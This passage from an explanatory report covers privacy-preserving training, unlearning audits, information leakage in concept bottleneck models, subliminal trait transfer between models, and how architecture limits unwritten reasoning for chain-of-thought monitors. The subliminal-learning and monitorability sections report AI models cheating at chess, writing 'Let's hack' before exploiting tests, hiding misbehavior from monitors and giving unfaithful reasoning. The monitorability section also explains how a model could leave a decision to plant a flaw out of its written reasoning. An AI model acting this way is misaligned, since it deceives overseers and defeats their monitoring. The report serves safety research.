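Private training can also protect repeated text better than its proof guarantees. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on data in which they had planted secret strings up to eight times. With ε from 0.05 to 16, they detected no memorization and extracted none of the strings. Without privacy, memorization rose from 0.007 for strings planted once to 0.552 for those planted eight times, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the private settings, the theoretical limit was too high to rule out substantial memorization, so the evidence for protection came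 from testing, as it would for a trained mitigation.

### Comparison with trained mitigations

Developers more often fine-tune an existing model on their own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes the aim of private fine-tuning as protecting that dataset from extraction. Trained mitigations are an alternative way to protect it.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The researchers trained Llama models to write the follow-up plan for each patient. The summaries contained names, but the plans did not need them. To test for leaks, they gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether its continuation contained any name from the dataset.

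The mitigations they tried included private fine-tuning with ε = 6 and two trained mitigations, unlearning and preference training. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, here by lowering the probability of chosen names. Preference training taught the model to prefer text with masked personal details to the original text. The table gives the quality of the follow-up plans (1 is best) and the number of names that matched. Results for the fine-tuned 1B models are averages over several training runs, and the others come from single runs.

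| Method | Quality, 1B | Matches, 1B | Quality, 8B | Matches, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.52 | 1,940 | 0.40 | 1,781 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 1,562 | 0.74 | 5,469 |
| Private fine-tuning | 0.70 | 327 | 0.72 | 1,177 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 1,631 | 0.64 | 1,195 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 1,343 | 0.70 | 18 |

No method prevented all leaks, but private fine-tuning worked best for the 1B model and varied least between runs. It lost its lead when the attacker also supplied the first letter of the name, with 7,013 matches compared to 6,930 for preference training and 9,835 for ordinary fine-tuning. For the 8B model, preference training did far better than every other method.

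The first row makes these counts hard to interpret. The models without fine-tuning had not been trained on the hospital's private records, yet they produced more than 1,700 matches, presumably by guessing common names. A match is therefore weak evidence of memorization. Che and colleagues found the same problem with planted secrets, where guessing alone reproduced 32% of the easily guessed ones but none of the 39 that were hard to guess. Preference training brought the 8B model's count far below that of the model without fine-tuning, so it probably taught the model to avoid names in general. This helps if people only use the model as intended, but the names may still be in the weights, and another prompt or more training could bring them out.

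The guarantee for private fine-tuning was also weak. With ε = 6, the factor e^ε is about 400, so an attacker who would otherwise guess a name once in 400 tries could extract it every time without violating the guarantee. The dataset did not record which summaries belonged to the same patient, so the guarantee protected single training examples rather than people. Most of the measured benefit therefore exceeds what the proof guarantees. The comparison also put unlearning at a disadvantage, because the researchers applied it to one set of names and tested it on others.

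### Removing personal data afterward

A person may ask a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it, and European law gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch guarantees that the new model contains nothing learned from those records, but this is very expensive for a large model. Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead, and the developer has to test whether it worked.

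A good test of unlearning is hard to design. Two models trained on the same data can differ because of their batch sizes, so an auditor who rejects any model that differs from a retrained one will reject some safe models. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes a test of whether the unlearned model's outputs are closer to those of a retrained model or to those of the original. The test correctly passed models retrained without the data to be forgotten. Of the approximate methods, only training on random labels passed, while further fine-tuning, pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening failed. The experiments used simplified versions of these methods, so the results don't show which would work best in practice.

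Whether a model passes an audit may also depend on which prompts the auditor tries. Che and colleagues showed that a text can count as forgotten under a standard check while a different prompt still retrieves it in full.

Unlearning aims to make a model match one trained without certain data, and private training partly achieves this in advance. Its guarantee compares the model with one trained without a given sequence, so if a person's data appears in only one sequence, a model with a small ε is already close to one that never saw that data. If the data appears in hundreds of sequences, the guarantee doesn't help unless the developer made the person the privacy unit before training.

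## Can a bottleneck keep hidden information out?

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a model. A developer can also limit what passes from one part of a system to another by sending everything through a bottleneck, which restricts how much information can pass or what kind. If a network has to reduce a photograph to a short list of named features before it chooses an answer, it seems that no other information about the photograph can get through.

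### A penalty and a hard limit

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal X into a short code T that keeps as much information as possible about something else, Y. For example, X might be the sounds of speech and Y the words. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* states the goal as minimizing

I(T; X) − β × I(T; Y),

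where I is mutual information and β is a positive number that sets how much a bit about Y is worth. When β is close to zero, the best code discards almost everything. When β is very large, the best code keeps whatever helps to predict Y.

This objective penalizes information in the code but doesn't forbid any of it. Suppose a fact takes up one bit of the code and supplies 0.1 bits of information about Y. Keeping the fact adds 1 to the objective and subtracts 0.1 × β, so the code that minimizes the objective keeps it whenever β is above 10.

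A hard limit on the number of values a code can take is a structural guarantee, whereas a penalty is a trained mitigation because its effect depends on what training finds. A code with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits, so a code with 16 values carries at most 4 bits, whatever the weights. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) gives two limits on what a code can convey about Y: the information that X contains about Y, which is the data-processing inequality again, and the number of values the code can take.

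### What a concept's score can carry

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, put named concepts at the bottleneck. The first part of the network takes an image and predicts concepts, such as a bird's wing color or beak shape. The second part predicts the label, such as the species, from the concepts alone. A person can read the predicted concepts to see why the model chose a label, and can correct any concept that is wrong.

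Many of these models are "soft", meaning that the second part receives a probability for each concept. That probability can carry information about more than that concept. Suppose the right label is "yes" whenever at least one of two concepts is present. The model could give concept 1 a score of 0.1 when neither is present and 0.4 when only concept 2 is. Both scores are below 0.5, so both correctly predict that concept 1 is absent. But the second part can read concept 2, and the label, from the score for concept 1.

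Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on this task and found such a pattern. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the score for concept 1 strongly predicted both the label and the other concept. They also describe how this leakage could mislead a doctor. A model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy might use the score for tumor grade to record whether the cancer has spread. If a doctor corrected the grade, the recommendation would then change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

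### Yes-or-no concepts

A "hard" model rounds each concept to yes or no before the second part receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared soft and hard models on artificial data whose concepts should not have helped to predict the label. The soft model was still highly accurate, but rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected if the concepts carried no useful information.

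Rounding limits the channel to one bit per concept, but most models have many concepts. Four yes-or-no concepts have 16 possible combinations, enough to give each of ten labels its own code. The table compares the number of concepts enough to encode the label with the number in three common image datasets, as listed in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026).

| Dataset | Labels | Bits needed to identify the label | Yes-or-no concepts needed | Concepts available |
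|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 3.3 | 4 | 143 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 6.6 | 7 | 892 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 7.6 | 8 | 112 |

A model for CIFAR-10 could therefore use four of its 143 concepts as a hidden code for the label and predict the other 139 as usual. Even if those four were always wrong, average concept accuracy would fall by at most 2.8 percentage points.

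The capacity limit does not prevent this, so the training procedure has to. Developers can train the two parts separately, so that the first part learns the concepts without receiving the labels. Parisini and colleagues say that a hard model trained this way by definition cannot leak, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may be a problem for any form of concept representation. Information can still leak through the first part's mistakes. If the first part wrongly reports black wings in every dark photograph, a second part trained on these predictions, rather than on the true concepts, can use "black wings" as a sign of a dark photograph.

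### Looking for leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much mutual information a concept's score and its true value each have with the label. If the score has more, the excess is leakage. They make the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

A low result on these measures can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied them to four designs, and one scored almost zero on both. That design predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so hiding extra information in the concepts would not have helped its predictions.

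*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual design has no true bottleneck. Training requires each concept's part of the representation to predict that concept, but does not require that part to exclude other information. In the worst case, a single part could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement.

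To test this, they left some attributes off the concept list and trained classifiers to predict them from the representation. They then added a penalty for any information that a concept's part of the representation contains beyond the concept itself. In the table, "hidden information" is the share of uncertainty about the left-out attributes that the representation removes beyond what the concepts explain. In MPI3D, the label is an object's shape and the left-out attribute is its horizontal position.

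| Model | Hidden information, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Hidden information, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| With a weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| With a strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, the concepts contain little information about shape. A model that used only rounded concepts reached 24.2%, so most of the ordinary concept bottleneck's 99.9% must have come from information outside the concepts. The strong penalty removed all the hidden information the classifiers could find, though a stronger classifier might find more. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty barely reduced the hidden information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult for varied images.

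Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among training images, so that each image's labels carried no information about the picture or its class. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. Two models that use yes-or-no concepts, a hard model and Park's own design, both scored 1.0%. A model that treats concepts as statistically dependent scored 5.0%. A "label-free" model, which takes its concepts from an image-and-text model and passes them on as continuous scores, scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when it had the correct concepts.

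*Concept Flow Models* (2026) helps explain this result. It proves that even random, meaningless concepts usually preserve the differences between classes once there are about as many concepts as numbers in the image's representation. Each continuous score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and with enough different sums one can solve for the numbers themselves. The paper proposes arranging the concepts in a tree of small decisions, each using only a few of them. This raises the number of random concepts needed to preserve those differences in proportion to the number of decisions, but it doesn't make leakage impossible.

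The hard model's result is good evidence that it did not leak in this test. But limited capacity cannot explain why it stayed at chance, because it had 892 yes-or-no concepts and seven would have been enough to encode the class. The way Park trained it must have mattered, and other training settings could give a different result.

### When leakage is useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are usually incomplete because experts cannot name and label everything that matters. A model that uses only the concepts on an incomplete list must be inaccurate.

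In one experiment, models had to identify birds from 22 concepts. A model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A second model, whose bottleneck also had 500 unnamed numbers that could carry any information, was right 73.3% of the time. Training also penalized the second model for wrong answers when the true concept values replaced its own, so its answers still improved when a person corrected its concepts. It used the concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. Of the five inputs with the most weight for each species, the two models shared 4.31 on average, compared with 4.45 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point.

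Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when the hidden information fills gaps in the concept list and stays separate from the parts a person corrects. Not all leakage meets this description, since some leaky models hardly responded to corrections without the extra penalty. The paper also accepts as legitimate the worry that leaked information may let a model use shortcuts that are unfair or violate privacy.

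The defense is convincing for a developer who wants accurate answers that an expert can partly understand and correct, but it doesn't help one who wants to keep certain information out. For example, if a hospital must make sure that a diagnosis does not depend on race, 500 unnamed numbers have more than enough capacity to encode the patient's race.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. If the teacher has an unwanted trait, the developers may delete every passage that mentions it. The filtered text is then a bottleneck, because the student receives nothing else from the teacher.

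Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, the copy named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Giving the teacher a trait slightly changes all its behavior, including the numbers it writes. If the student started from the same weights, a small training step toward imitating any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes later findings that most of the effect comes from a few positions in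 the text, where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

The student can acquire behaviors as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

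Even short lists of numbers can carry a lot of information. In the chess experiment, each answer contained up to ten numbers of at most three digits. Ten such numbers can carry almost 100 bits, and the 100,000 answers together almost 10 million, though predictable sequences carry far less. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which resemble the scores in a soft concept model. When the French experiment used only the chosen tokens, it needed 50 times as much data and had a weaker effect.

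### Text that contradicts the trait

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested a much stricter filter. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase sentences faithfully. Some sentences had nothing to do with animals, and others insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". A second model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, and they kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed any paraphrase of the unrelated sentences that contained words linked to the animal.

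They trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked the copies 50 questions about their favorite animal. The table shows how much more often these copies named the animal than copies trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction.

| Teacher's favorite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
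| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |

Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. When a teacher without the instruction paraphrased the insults, its students named dolphins 34.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original model's 31.8%. The team found that teachers had softened or reversed the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases. The experiment covered only one model and only harmless preferences, and no one checked the paraphrases by hand.

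### Why filtering by meaning fails

A filter that checks only meaning cannot block information hidden in the wording, because a writer can express the same meaning in many ways. If a sentence has 16 equally faithful paraphrases, the choice among them can carry 4 bits, and 10,000 such choices can carry 40,000 bits. A model has the same freedom in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

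Even simple patterns can carry a trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its sequences with each number. They then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed every other pattern. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of open models.

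Deleting a word from the training signal doesn't stop a student model from learning to favor it either. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students on a teacher's next-token probabilities but left out the name the teacher favored. The students' probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. Language models represent related words in similar ways, so raising the probability of words related to the name also raises the name's probability. Madl could stop this by editing the student's output weights to separate the name from those words. But the edit requires knowing which name to look for, and it doesn't apply to every trait. A tendency to agree with users also passed to students, and four different audits failed to detect it.

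### Teachers and students with different base models

If subliminal learning depends on shared starting weights, a developer might prevent it by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's. Several experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models with 7 billion weights each, in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

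Tang and colleagues then ran thousands of students and found transfer in every combination they tried. The table shows how many students favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
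| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

When the teacher and student were different models, the effect was usually much smaller, which may be why smaller studies missed it. But in one case, a student's preference rose by 61.1 points even though its starting weights and data order differed from the teacher's. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher built on a different model had more effect than one built on the student's own base model. Most of the detailed experiments used very small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed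 long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

Choosing a different base model is therefore a sensible precaution. It often weakens the effect but doesn't rule it out, so the developer still has to test the student for traits that may be hard to anticipate.

The data-processing inequality shows what a structural fix would require. If the student receives nothing from the teacher except the data, then

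I(trait; student) ≤ I(trait; data).

The right-hand side is zero only if the data would have the same distribution whether or not the teacher had the trait. Deleting mentions of the trait does not ensure this, but training on the original sentences instead of the teacher's paraphrases would, because the teacher had no influence on the originals. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

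When the teacher does influence the data, a bottleneck can guarantee a limit on how much information passes, but not on what that information means. How useful the limit is depends on the size of the secret. A 4-bit channel cannot send a 128-bit encryption key in one message, but it can in 32 messages. In the loan example, an applicant's group takes only one bit, so even a channel limited to a single yes or no can transmit it.

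## Does a model's architecture force its reasoning into readable text?

Developers run automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and flag signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Monitors can only catch what the model writes down, so their usefulness depends on how much reasoning the model can do without writing. The architecture of the usual kind of language model limits this unwritten reasoning.

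### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, from first to last, in a process called a forward pass. Attention lets each layer use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. Hidden results can therefore move up the stack and forward through the text, but they can't move back down. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, when the model adds it to the text for the next pass.

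Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, with no shortcut. If the full stack of layers can do 50 steps, the computation must go through the stack at least 20 times. Intermediate results must therefore return to the first layer at least 19 times, and they can only do so as written tokens. More passes without written tokens don't help, because a later pass can use an earlier pass's hidden results only at a higher layer than the one that produced them. The chain soon runs out of layers.

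In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base an argument for monitoring on this fact. They distinguish two reasons a model might reason in writing: necessity, when it can't do the task otherwise, and propensity, when it tends to write its reasoning down anyway. The architecture supports only necessity. Propensity comes from training, and later training can remove it. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but the researchers say it is unclear how much of this openness comes from necessity.

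The architecture forces a model to do long reasoning through tokens, but it doesn't make the model write in plain language. In principle, the model could give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect people to understand the text by default because models first learn language by imitating human writing.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a measurement. It uses circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation, instead of a count of layers, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers do more than others.

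A circuit breaks a calculation into small operations. Each one either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so they don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers one after another gives a depth of seven, but adding them in pairs gives a depth of three, because eight numbers become four, then two, then one.

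The depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same outputs. The definition limits the circuit's size because otherwise any calculation would count as shallow, since a huge table of precomputed answers could replace it.

A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of calculation between points where people can read what the model is doing, such as its written tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The hidden neurons then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

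| Part of the network | Multiply | Add in pairs | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input per neuron) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs per neuron) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If people could read the numbers that leave the first hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would be 4 + 3 = 7.

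Nine is an upper bound, because someone might find a shallower circuit for the same network. Finding the shallowest one is usually intractable, but an upper bound is enough to limit hidden reasoning. The bound also holds for any weights, so the architecture guarantees it.

The same method gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating written tokens as the readable points. In the formulas, T is the text's length in tokens.

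| Model | Bound for text of length T | Bound at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 to the largest model's bound, because adding twice as many numbers in pairs takes one more round. These figures are counts of small arithmetic operations, and nobody knows how many a model needs for one step of a plan.

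### How depth grows in other designs

Other architectures let a model carry hidden results further. A recurrent network passes hidden numbers from each token to the next, so a chain of calculation can grow with the length of the text. In latent reasoning, a model feeds the output of its last layer back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A model could also store hidden numbers in memory, then read, process and rewrite them across many conversations.

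The table applies the growth formulas from Brown-Cohen and colleagues to an imaginary model with L = 60 layers and D = 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. The text has T = 65,536 tokens, and the model takes R = 10,000 reasoning steps. The last column doubles both T and R.

| Design | Growth formula | Result | Result after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable text | L × (log₂ T + log₂ D) | 1,680 | 1,740 |
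| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log₂ D | about 790,000 | about 1.6 million |
| Latent reasoning | L × R × (log₂ T + log₂ D) | 16.8 million | 34.8 million |
| Unreadable lasting memory | none | no limit | no limit |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how depth grows but don't give a real model's depth. The row for latent reasoning also depends on the assumption that nobody can interpret the hidden numbers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether that is true.

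### Which text counts as readable

These calculations depend on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or examining what training pushed the text to become. In September 2026, the AI safety organization Redwood Research published a more specific rule based on the second idea, first on its blog and later as a paper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count text as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

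- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, which includes code and images as well as prose.
- The model can't output anything beyond the tokens it learned this way, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning.
- The developer has not directly changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

Some developers have trained models to reason with invented tokens that don't belong to any human language. These tokens fail the second condition, so 1,000 steps of this reasoning have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. The third condition is needed because a developer could convert a model's hidden numbers into English-looking sentences after every pass, then convert them back before the next one. The sentences might look like reasoning but would only be a code for the hidden numbers.

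Anyone who knows the architecture, the training plan and how the developer intends to run the model can check these conditions before training starts, whereas testing how well monitors work requires a finished model. A company can therefore use depth to decide whether to build a design.

For the same reason, the measure doesn't account for how later training changes the text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, may gradually turn its chain of thought into gibberish. The text would still count as readable, because nobody can predict how garbled it will become. Sheffield and colleagues also worry that requiring clear English would push companies to train the text to look clean, which could make it less honest. Two models with the same measured depth may therefore differ greatly in how much a person can learn from their reasoning, and the researchers recommend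 testing that separately.

The Redwood team also counts operations differently, using circuits that can merge several small operations into one. This lowers the depth bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 without any change to the model. Depths are comparable only when they are counted by the same rules, so the team suggests that companies that keep their designs secret report their models' depths as multiples of a public model's depth.

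A high depth doesn't always let a model do more hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, runs two short routines in each of its 61 layers to rescale some numbers. Each routine adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200, but handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues accept that this added depth can't support dangerous reasoning and call the result a flaw in their definition. A model's depth can also be lower than the way it runs suggests. Mamba, a type of recurrent model, usually passes hidden numbers from token to token, but a much shallower calculation gives the same outputs, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

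### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 separate layers but requires storing only half as many. The model can therefore do more computation before it has to write anything.

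Many safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face that July.

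Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim noted that Pachocki did not deny that the models use recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra is unlike the latent reasoning models in the table, whose depth grows with every step, and it still has to write down long chains of reasoning.

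But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how Astra differs from the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. They estimate that ordinary scaling doubles depth only every three to four years.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well a monitor could use Astra's chain of thought to work out what it had done. Most of the decrease came from shorter and less informative text, and Astra more often wrote almost nothing. When the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared, but it remained in a few tests. For example, a hint in a health question could change Astra's answer while its written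 reasoning gave an unrelated justification.

The cause is disputed. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and gave three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself free of training pressure.
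- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pre-training lets models do more without any written reasoning.

None of these is a change of architecture. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 argument, who was working at OpenAI by then, also attributed the decrease to more intelligent models. One would expect a more capable model's reasoning to be shorter anyway, since it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

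Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth could still be a significant factor. The system card doesn't settle the question. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but it doesn't say the same about monitorability as a whole. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare two versions of the model that differ only in depth.

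### How much Astra can do without writing

Researchers can also measure unwritten reasoning directly by making a model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. They report a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. According to the system card, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes for math problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

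*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by an outside team, used a wider range of tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting a curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The team thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour.

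The researchers think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Their earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, and they had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks, since adding three of them instead of ten would roughly double it. The horizon for tasks that Astra gets right 80% of the time is less sensitive to them, rising from 1 minute without them to 1.5 minutes with them.

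Astra's abilities were also uneven. It always managed to follow a trail of up to ten references through a list, but solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles. A time horizon can't be converted into a depth, because a person may spend 20 minutes on steps that a network can do in parallel, or on finding a fact that the network has memorized.

### What the model can leave unwritten

The depth limit restricts how long a chain of unwritten steps can be, but the model can still do a huge number of steps in parallel. In the outside team's tests, adding the irrelevant numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition math by about 12 points. The numbers probably helped because the model can calculate at every token, so a longer prompt lets it do more steps in parallel, while the longest chain hardly grows.

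A model can also write down the harmless part of its reasoning and leave out the rest. Writing a long program may take thousands of dependent steps, but deciding to plant a flaw in it may take very few. The chain of thought could then show all the programming without revealing the decision. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes hide misbehavior from monitors when told to, but not when the hidden task itself required long reasoning. This fits the argument from architecture, which only covers tasks that take too many steps for the model to do without writing them down.

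Developers have to use training to make the text more informative than the architecture requires. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically for this purpose made their behavior easier to predict from their chains of thought, even when their monitorability had already declined. The researchers say that further work has to establish how well the gains survive more training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

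No amount of ordinary training removes the depth limit, but a developer can change the model's design to raise it by adding loops, or remove it in practice by letting the model reason in hidden numbers for thousands of steps. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies, which might copy the technique and take it further. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track and publish the depth of their models, so that outsiders can see when a new design allows much more unwritten reasoning than the last.

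## Can isolating parts of a system stop hidden instructions and data from spreading?

A transformer's depth limits how much hidden reasoning one model can do. A developer can also split a task among several model calls, each with its own prompt and no memory of the others, and control what each call receives. Researchers call this factored cognition.

Ought, a research nonprofit, developed the idea in the late 2010s, partly by testing whether people who each saw only a small part of a problem could solve it together. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based a training proposal called iterated amplification on the same idea. A person answers a hard question with help from many copies of a model, each working on a subquestion. A new model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats with copies of the new model. Ought and Christiano mainly wanted to supervise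 work that is too hard for one person to check, not to keep information out. The new model removes the separation, because it answers the whole question in one call. But as long as the calls are separate, each call's output can depend only on what that call received.

### Judging skills without the name

Suppose a company is deciding whether to interview Maria Lopez for a job that requires programming skills and experience leading a team. A program sends her list of projects to one call, which scores her skills from 1 to 5, and her job history to another call, which scores her leadership. Neither call receives her name.

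If changing the name doesn't change the prompt for the skills call, the skills score can't depend on the name, just as with redaction. But this guarantee covers only that call, so another call can still use the name, for example to write the invitation.

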